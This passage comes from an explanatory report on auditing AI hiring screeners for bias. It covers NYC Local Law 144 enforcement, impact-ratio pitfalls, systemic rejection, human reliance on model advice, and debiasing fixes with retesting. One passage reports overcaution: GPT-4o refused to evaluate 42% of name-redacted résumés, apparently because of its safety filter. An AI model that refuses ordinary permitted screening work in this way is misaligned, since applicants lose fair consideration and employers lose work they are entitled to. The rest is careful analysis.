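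DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

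The text of the law does not require a complaint before DCWP can enforce it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller disagreed, according to Timko and Schmidt. DCWP could therefore have looked for expired audits itself, but it did not routinely identify audit dates, and the city keeps no central register of audits.

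Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But much of DCWP's recent activity concerns prices and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the new capacity will go to Local Law 144.

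### What the calculation leaves out

The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. A tool that rejected everybody over 50 could still have ratios of 1.00, even though age discrimination is the central claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas, also list demographic coverage among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

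The ratios also don't account for qualifications. In the worked example, suppose 360 of the 600 White applicants and 180 of the 400 Black applicants have a required accounting certificate. A tool that rejects everyone without the certificate and advances five-sixths of the certificate holders of each race would produce the 300 and 150 in the table. The ratio would be 0.75 even though the tool treats certificate holders of both races alike. Conversely, a tool that marks down Black applicants could have a ratio of 1.00 if those applicants were better qualified on average.

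Missing demographic data can matter even more. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. To see how much this could change a ratio, they assumed that all $x$ unknown applicants belonged to one group $a$. If $n_a$ known members of that group applied and $s_a$ of them advanced, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

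$$\frac{s_a}{n_a + x} \le S_a \le \frac{s_a + x}{n_a + x}$$

If the worked example included another 100 applicants of unknown race, and all of them were Black, the Black selection rate could range from 150/500 to 250/500. With the White rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.00. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of them. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

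An auditor can narrow the range by also reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, which the law does not require. If 45 of the 100 advanced, the ratio must be between 0.66 and 0.88, again assuming a White rate of 50%.

### The case for keeping the law simple

A more complete audit would cost more and give the auditor more choices. Adjusting for qualifications, which sounds fairer, would require someone to decide which qualifications count, and an employer could pick the set that makes the gap disappear. The current ratios need only two counts per group, so a reader can check them with a calculator. DCWP said it left test data unregulated to allow "flexibility and development of best practices" in a fast-changing field, but auditors have used that flexibility to test random numbers, which weakens the argument.

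Even a crude calculation can affect what employers do. Wright and colleagues think the law is most useful for making employers measure results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This doesn't show that its hiring became fairer, since the people who replaced the tool may be more biased.

Most of the problems in the published audits could be fixed without a more complicated formula. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register of audits, a standard format and a requirement to keep old versions online. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, which would remove the main excuse for not publishing an audit.

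They also suggest that a future law could set a minimum impact ratio. This would be harder to do well because each audit has up to 23 ratios, some from very small groups, and a fair tool could easily fall below 0.8 on at least one of them by chance. A minimum would therefore need a significance test or a minimum group size.

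## Why an audit result can differ from harm in use

Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine results from several employers and many kinds of jobs. The combined numbers can show little disparity even if some jobs have a serious one. A system can also pass an audit and still harm applicants for other reasons, or do badly in an audit and harm very few.

### Averages over many jobs

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

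| Job | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Finance | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

The impact ratio for both jobs together is 1.00, but for Black applicants to the finance job it is 0.60.

Bommasani and colleagues found a milder version of this at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on online games. Overall, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants were selected, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of the positions the researchers could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning that the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Without the correction, the share would have been 17.6%.

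The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The 5.3% of positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at those positions as often as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article about the study, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.

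Comparing each group with the group that did best at a position makes false alarms more likely. But the same procedure found adverse impact against White applicants at only 0.5% of positions and against Hispanic applicants at 0.8%, so false alarms probably explain little of the 10.6%.

The result is more striking because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from every model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company examined seven models and confirmed that it had done so during training. The later disparities probably arose because the people who applied differed from the people in the vendor's test data. Testing a model before release therefore doesn't replace checking real decisions at each position.

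The software in the study was not a language model, and the data end in 2022. Most applicants did not give their race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that this hides some adverse impact. They also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

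Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 60% for every group and another has a rate of 20%. If 80% of White applicants apply to the first job, 80% of Black applicants apply to the second, and the rest of each group apply to the other job, the overall selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor who sees a low pooled ratio should check individual jobs before attributing the disparity to the model.

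### Rejection by every employer

Two screening tools can have the same selection rates but affect applicants very differently. Suppose both reject half of all applicants, with no difference by race or sex. The first rejects a new random half each time, so only about 6% of people who apply to four employers using it are rejected by all four. The second always rejects the same people, so 50% are rejected by all four. An audit of selection rates at any one employer would give both tools the same result.

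Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome systemic rejection, and parts of the pymetrics system made it more likely. Every applicant played the same 12 core games, and the company reused the results for any other application within 330 days. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at any other using the same model while the stored results were in use.

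Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. As a rough comparison, if each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% would fail at all four:

$$0.42^4 \approx 0.03$$

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate to calculate how many people would be rejected from every position they applied to if the decisions were independent. The actual number was higher, however many positions people applied to. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

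The recruitment blog placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]* objects that 84% of applicants applied to only one position and 0.02% to ten. The 4% figure does rest on only 522 people, about 21 of whom failed everywhere. The evidence for smaller numbers of applications is much stronger, because more than half a million people applied at least twice, and 10% of those who applied to four positions is about 3,600 people. People who appear only once may also have applied to employers that used other vendors, but these data don't include those applications.

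A more serious problem with the comparison to independent decisions is that even employers that never shared any software would often reject the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the experiment by Kline and colleagues on 108 large US companies, and found that rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing. With real applicants, whose qualifications vary, human employers might also agree more often than chance would predict. The study therefore shows that one vendor's decisions were correlated, but not how much more correlated they were than ordinary hiring decisions would have been.

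Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether applying more widely would help. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 people, the least successful of whom passed 52 models. Because people don't apply for every kind of job, the researchers also limited each person to models for related positions. Under that limit, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

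No comparable data exist for language models, but the same problem could arise if many vendors build their products on a few underlying models. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or a base model. To test for this, an auditor could send the same base profiles through several products and count how many are rejected by all of them.

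### What people do with a biased recommendation

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Whether that protects applicants depends on how the person responds to the model's advice, which an audit of the model alone doesn't measure.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified men. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes per job. They first chose without recommendations, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias matched the rates the researchers had measured in three real embedding models.

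Since the fifth applicant was unqualified, a sensible participant had to pick either two White applicants or one. The table shows how often participants picked two for the better-paid jobs, and how often the recommendations favored White applicants:

| Recommendations | Favored White applicants | Participants picked two White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White applicants | 74% | 75% |
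| Complete bias toward White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias toward other applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the complete bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor tended to follow some of them.

This experiment probably exaggerates how far recruiters would follow a model when applicants clearly differ. Participants had to choose between equally good applicants, and following the recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. They were also members of an online survey panel, not professional recruiters, and a bad choice had no consequences for them.

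The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. This is weak evidence for using such tests in training, because the effect varied with the type of job and no direct comparison between people who took the test before choosing candidates and those who took it afterward was statistically significant.

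Professionals did not reliably correct biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and earned more for choosing people who had performed well in an earlier task. One group had no AI advice. A second had advice from a simple statistical model that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this advice might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed it as often as the second group followed the fairer advice.

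The professionals followed both kinds of advice equally often, but the EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, said of the same study that they "largely ignored AI advice". Unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the professionals compared applicants who could differ in income, education and interview score, and they had money at stake. The fairer model reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. An audit of that model would have shown no bias by nationality, but the final choices still had some.

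In the best field evidence, recruiters improved on the model's list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a text-matching model recommended 100 people from a résumé database. Recruiters could use that list, search the database themselves or do both. They could not see names, photos, birth dates or gender. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

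| Stage, where recruiters looked at the model's list | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the model's list | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching afterward | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |

When recruiters ignored the list, the figure was 0.81. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produced the most balanced result. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may be due to differences between the jobs. The increase from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because it compares selections for the same vacancies.

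None of these values measures discrimination directly, because the comparison includes everyone in the database, not just qualified people. If Jobindex had many construction vacancies, for example, a fair list could contain mostly men. Still, the recruiters at Jobindex clearly did more than copy the model. They could search for other people, while participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could only choose from five applicants. An employer that wants human review to work should probably give reviewers the time and tools to look beyond the model's list. The auditor should measure selection rates before and after the review.

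### A model that treats everyone equally badly

A model that gives every applicant 92 out of 100 is useless for screening, even though it has a callback gap of zero and an impact ratio of 1.00. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested for this problem in the free versions of eight chatbots available in mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

In the bias test, Grok 3 looked close to ideal. Changing the name made no difference to its average scores for a finance résumé or a human-resources (HR) résumé. The next test put résumés against the wrong jobs. These are the scores two chatbots gave three applicants for the same HR job:

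| Résumé | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-center team manager in banking | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Grok barely distinguished between the right applicant and the wrong ones, so its equal scores for different names are weak evidence of fairness.

Another test compared two résumés from service workers applying for a finance director job. Neither applicant was qualified, but one résumé contained financial terms in meaningless contexts, such as overhearing customers talk about working capital. Grok gave the plain résumé 15 and the one with financial terms 92. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

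Grok may have some ability to judge résumés, since it correctly rejected the plain service résumé, but it seems to have relied heavily on vocabulary. The audit used only a handful of résumés, and newer models may do better. It mainly shows that a bias result is hard to interpret until the model has passed a basic test of competence. An auditor can easily run one by scoring each base profile against both the right job and an unrelated one. If the bookkeeper profile scores as well for a chef's job as for a bookkeeping job, the employer shouldn't use the tool, regardless of its callback gap.

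A model's poor judgment can also harm some groups more than others. For example, applicants who can pay for résumé advice are more likely to know which terms to include. A name swap would not reveal this disparity because both versions of the résumé contain the same terms.

### A preference for the model's own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and an employer may screen those résumés with the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether using the same model as the employer gives applicants an advantage. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model they tested wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. The researchers then gave the model the original summary and its own, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger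 one.

After adjusting for features of the writing such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the major models. This is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. If $p$ is the chance that it chose its own, the difference is

$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

A self-preference of 82% therefore means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time.

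"Self-preference" may not be the best name for all of these results. DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own summaries to those by Llama 3.3 and, less strongly, to those by GPT-4o. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own summaries over another model's. With those two screeners, much of the advantage may go to anyone who uses a good language model. Some of the advantage may also reflect better writing, since a statistical adjustment for word choice and tone can't fully capture quality.

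Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Accounting was among the fields with the largest differences. If the bookkeeper had a 20% chance of being shortlisted with a résumé she wrote herself, using the employer's model would raise it to between 25% and 32%.

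The advantage from a rewritten summary is probably smaller in practice. The test gave the models only the two summaries and made them choose one, while a real screener also reads about the applicant's jobs and skills, which rewriting the summary does not change. The models tested are also more than a year old. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by combining its votes with those of smaller models.

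An audit that changes only names can't detect a model's preference for résumés it wrote, because both résumés in a matched pair have the same author. An outcome audit might also show little. Suppose applicants have a 30% chance of being selected if they use the employer's model and a 20% chance if they don't, and that 60% of men and 40% of women use it. The selection rates would be 26% for men and 24% for women, an impact ratio of 0.92. That passes the four-fifths rule, although applicants who don't use the model are a third less likely to be selected than those who do.

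To detect a preference based on who or what wrote a profile, the auditor has to compare versions of each profile written by a person and by two or three different models. The test works only if the auditor knows which detail to change, as with the housing vouchers that SafeRent's score ignored.

### When a laboratory gap overstates the harm

When Rozado made models choose between two similar applicants, they picked women 13.8 percentage points more often than men. If 5% of an employer's real comparisons were that close, and the preference didn't affect the rest, the overall difference would be about 0.7 points.

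The employer may also remove the information that caused the gap, for example by using software that deletes names before the model reads the résumé. A gap caused by names alone would then affect no one, though colleges and other clues may still matter. An auditor who tests the model directly would miss this safeguard.

Later hiring stages can also reduce a gap, but the effect depends on how the auditor measures it. Suppose a model advances 40% of men and 35% of women, and the employer hires one in ten of the advanced applicants from each group. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to half a point, since 4% of men and 3.5% of women get jobs. The impact ratio stays at 0.875, so women are still an eighth less likely to be hired. Human reviewers would reduce this relative difference only if they hired a larger share of the advanced women than of the advanced men, and they could also increase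 it.

A gap can also sound large when it is reported in standard deviations. The largest gap in *Fairness Is Not Enough* was 6.9 standard deviations, but only 6.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Finally, an applicant may encounter several models that favor different groups. Gao and colleagues found race gaps in both directions. Such gaps would partly cancel out for someone who applies to many employers using different models, but if the employers all used the same model, its gap would affect every application. It is therefore hard to estimate lost jobs from a laboratory result without knowing how many employers use the model and what they do with its answers.

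### The data an auditor would need

Answering these questions takes records from the system in use:

| Data | What an auditor can learn | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Score, decision and position for each application, with the applicant's race, sex and age | Whether any single job has a disparity | The vendor, or the employer for its own jobs |
| An anonymous applicant number that stays the same across employers | Whether the same people fail everywhere | The vendor |
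| What the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer then did | Whether people copy or correct the model | The employer |
| Later job performance | Whether the scores predict good work | The employer |
| The prompt, the model version and the exact text the model received | Whether the result can be reproduced, and what caused it | The vendor |

Job performance is hard to use in an audit because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. One solution is to interview a small random sample of applicants with low scores and see how they do.

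Demographic data are often missing because collecting them looks risky. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and age in 2021 so that recruiters could not consider them. Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, which was possible for about 95% of people and highly accurate for that group. Race is much harder to infer this way. A company can avoid the problem by collecting the information separately and hiding it from both recruiters and the screening model.

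An employer is in the best position to get the vendor's records, because it can demand them in the contract before it buys the product. But it usually can't see data from the vendor's other clients, so it can't test for systemic rejection. People who sue can ask a court to order disclosure, but this is slow and may not produce the right data. For example, the records the plaintiffs obtained in *Mobley v. Workday* contain no ages.

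Government agencies could obtain more data. Large US employers already send the EEOC yearly counts of their workers by race and sex, but these counts don't include rejected applicants. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from vendors, which can track one applicant across many employers. The EEOC seems unlikely to do this while it is abandoning disparate impact, so state agencies may be more likely to.

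Independent researchers mostly depend on a company's goodwill for access. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, told the University of Washington that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible". The pymetrics agreement, which gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication, shows that companies can grant access on reasonable terms. But pymetrics was unusually open and had already published research on its own fairness.

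Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. A similar rule for hiring would need a different threshold, since a vendor with only a few hundred customers can affect millions of applicants.

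## Correcting a biased screener and testing it again

When an audit finds a gap, the vendor usually proposes a fix and asks the auditor to confirm that it works. Each fix below reduced a gap in at least one test but has also failed or caused side effects.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

In 2023, adding an instruction to the prompt looked like a good way to reduce bias. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2 that a technical quirk had forced them to include the person's full profile, that using protected characteristics was illegal, and that it should decide as if it had seen a redacted version. This lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15, a difference that would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 54%. Decisions with and without the instruction correlated at about 0.92, so the model had not become fairer just by giving everyone the same answer.

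Karvonen and Marks included one of Tamkin and colleagues' warnings among their four instructions, and large gaps still appeared once the prompt described a real employer. These are the gaps in favor of Black candidates, in percentage points, with Meta's details in the prompt:

| Model | Reminder of the law | Warning against favoring or disfavoring any group | Request to check for hidden assumptions | Long statement on fairness |
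|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

No instruction worked best for every model. The request to check for hidden assumptions gave Gemini its smallest gap, but gave Mistral Small and GPT-4o their largest. An employer that finds an effective wording may lose the benefit when it changes models. Every prompt contained one of the four instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without any.

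*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested whether telling a model to disregard a candidate's name and sex reduces bias. Five models scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it. This reduction in the gap was not significant, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

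Asking for reasons is not a dependable fix either. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by asking them to explain their answers, adding a statement about diversity and fairness, or doing both. Neither change consistently reduced bias, though the paper measured bias with p-values, which are a poor guide to the size of a gap. More clearly, asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, which would lower the impact ratio even if the gap stayed the same.

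### Removing names

Deleting the name is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. In the Japanese experiment, software replaced every name with a placeholder, and nearly all of the advantage for women disappeared. This was bound to happen because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The result shows that the software can find names, but it doesn't show that the software can hide an applicant's sex on a real résumé.

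GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer that treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned those applicants away for no reason.

Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and sex besides names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or White men or women. The models they tested identified the intended ethnicity and sex with F1 scores above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means no errors. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but sex became clear only as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added.

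The clues also affected the results. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked first most often, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. When the models compared each version with the plain résumé, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and human readers identified the groups almost perfectly too, so subtler résumés may produce smaller gaps. Some details, such as membership in a robotics club, could also be relevant to the job. But in a further test of four models, the Chinese version won most often even when the résumés differed only in the language listed, and no job required a particular language.

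A name can still affect a résumé's wording after it is deleted, because a chatbot that writes an applicant's résumé usually sees the name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write résumés in German from 30 real job-seeker profiles under 40 names. They then removed the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. Given one résumé that ChatGPT or Gemini had written under a man's name and one under a woman's, the classifier could tell which was which about 90% of the time. It could barely distinguish résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German names.

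The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often in résumés for women. ChatGPT's résumés for men more often contained the gendered alternative, *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one form. Merging all three words would remove this clue, but another model's résumés may contain a different one. As Leininger and colleagues point out, a classifier's ability to detect sex doesn't prove that a screener would act on it.

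Removing names is still worthwhile because it is easy and blocks the most direct signal. An auditor should test the system with redaction on, and vary colleges, languages and activities instead of names.

### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the signal inside the model instead. They used affine concept editing, which gives every application the same value on an internal measure of race or sex. It works on activations, another word for the hidden states described earlier, and has four steps:

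1. Run texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, through the model and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the list to length 1. The result is a direction, $u$.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint, $b = \frac{1}{2}(\langle r_+,u\rangle + \langle r_-,u\rangle)$. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results.
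4. While the model reads an application, move each activation $v$ to the midpoint along that direction.

With one direction for race and one for sex, the last step is

$$v' = v - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, sex}\}} \left(\langle v,u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

Suppose the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 7, so the midpoint is 5. The edit moves an application at 6.4 down by 1.4 and one at 3.5 up by 1.5, so both end at 5. Their activations don't change in any direction at right angles to the race direction. Karvonen and Marks made this edit in every layer and for every piece of text. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

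The edit worked on four open models in the realistic prompts. The remaining gaps, averaged over the four instructions, were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Mistral Small's racial gap fell from about 11 points to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short decision questions, not résumés, so the edit was not tailored to the test. The edit also reduced the gaps that came from colleges, which filtering out names would not remove.

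The averages make the result look a little better than it would for a single employer, which uses only one prompt. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's average sex gap after the edit was 0.7 points in favor of women. Under individual instructions, the gap ranged from 5.4 points in favor of women to 3.2 in favor of men. Each of those two figures comes from only 222 pairs, so chance may explain much of the range, but the experiment can't rule out gaps of several points under a single prompt.

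Three of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

Gemma-3 12B also accepted more candidates after the edit, 67% instead of 54%. The correction of bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, can't fully explain this increase. Before the edit, the model accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and closing that gap would not by itself raise both rates to 67%. An employer might have to reset its cut-off. Neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate shows whether the edited model is still more likely to accept better-qualified applicants.

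The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An employer that runs an open model can use it, but a customer of a closed model such as GPT-4o can't. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so it may not work for bias involving age, disability or other ethnic groups.

### Rewriting every application in one style

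If writing style causes a gap, an employer could have a model rewrite every text in the same style before the screener reads it. Priest tried this on 500 of the consumer complaints described earlier, each in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 versions in plain, neutral and polite language.

GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles fell by 94%, and its gap between high- and low-status styles by 87%, on a scale from 0 (no remedy) to 2 (money). The improvement was smaller for the decision that matters most to customers, whether they receive money. The education gap in the share receiving it fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap from 0.80 to 0.42. Neither remaining gap was distinguishable from zero.

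The same rewriting reversed two gaps in Jev, the model that returns probabilities. Jev had slightly favored older and college-educated styles, and afterward it favored younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. Rewriting also didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable. Even a majority vote over three standard styles reduced disagreement between versions of a complaint only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance.

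Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other models compared 150 rewritten texts with the originals, and at least one of them flagged an important change in an estimated 6.5% of cases, though they rarely agreed. In a job application, such a change could leave out the bookkeeper's accounting certificate. Priest recommends keeping the original text for human review, partly because rewriting removes signs of distress.

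### Legal limits on adjusting scores

If women score 3 points lower than men, the simplest correction is to add 3 points to every woman's score. In US hiring, this conflicts with Title VII, which, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose model favors women can't subtract points from their scores either.

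It is less certain that a language model's rating of a résumé counts as an employment-related test. Even if it doesn't, the general ban on hiring discrimination in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* would probably rule out the same adjustment. The provision on scores covers only employment, but a landlord or lender that used different cut-offs by race would still risk a claim of disparate treatment under housing or credit law.

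Employers can't safely ignore the gap either, because applicants can still sue over an adverse impact the employer can't justify. The safer corrections change the rule for everyone, for example by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict good work or switching to a model with a smaller gap.

Name removal, neutral instructions and standard rewriting all meet that condition, but an instruction to prefer women when candidates are tied does not. Affine concept editing is harder to classify. The developer uses race and sex to find the directions and intends the edit to change results. But the edit applies the same formula to every application without using the applicant's race, which makes it more like deleting a name than adding points. Courts do not appear to have ruled on it. An auditor can at least check whether the corrected system uses the applicant's recorded race or sex to calculate a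 score.

### The retest

A vendor can keep adjusting a fix until the original test applications pass, so the retest needs new base profiles and new names. The auditor should run the old and corrected versions on the same new applications. Chance often exaggerates the gaps that attract attention in a first audit, so they tend to shrink on a second test even if the system hasn't changed.

Suppose the gap falls from 3.0 points in the old version to 1.2 in the corrected one, each with a standard error of 0.7. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the fix worked. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 1.8-point reduction is

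$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 1.0$$

and its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.7. The 90% interval for the remaining gap reaches 2.4 points, so the retest also fails to exclude a 2-point gap. Priest had a similar problem when repeating the rewriting test on 100 complaints, which were too few to confirm the earlier improvement.

The retest must use the same response formats as the first audit, because changing the format can make bias appear to fall. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing models to choose between two résumés produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 across 41,717 comparisons, which it attributes to format and position rather than real bias. If the first audit forced a choice and the retest allowed ties, the ratio could improve greatly without any change to the model. The retest should also include the fullest workplace prompt and at least one demographic signal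 other than a name, since several of these fixes fail under those conditions.

Next, the auditor checks that qualifications still count. One way is to remove the accounting certificate from a set of profiles and measure how far the selection rate falls before and after the correction:

$$R = \frac{\text{fall in selection rate, corrected version}}{\text{fall in selection rate, old version}}$$

If removing the certificate lowered the rate by 30 points before the correction and 28 points after it, $R$ is 0.93, and the correction has preserved most of the model's response to the certificate. If the drop after the correction is only 10 points, $R$ is 0.33, and the gap may have closed because the model has stopped distinguishing between applicants. In Priest's similar test with facts about bank errors, the ratio stayed between 0.96 and 1.02.

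The auditor should also compare the overall selection rate, the number of refusals and how often identical requests get different answers. They should check gaps for groups that the fix did not target, as the reversal in Jev shows.

A passing result applies only to the model version and prompt the auditor tested. The racial gap Gao and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models changed direction between versions, so a correction for one version could be useless or harmful in the next. The employer's contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model, prompt, parser or cut-off, and each change should trigger a new audit.

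To catch unannounced changes, the employer can rerun a fixed set of matched applications every week and compare the answers with the previous ones. Some answers will differ even when nothing has changed. When Priest resubmitted identical complaints to GPT-4o-mini, 97.2% of the decisions matched the earlier ones. The employer needs to measure this normal rate of disagreement first, then order a new audit when the rate rises clearly above it.
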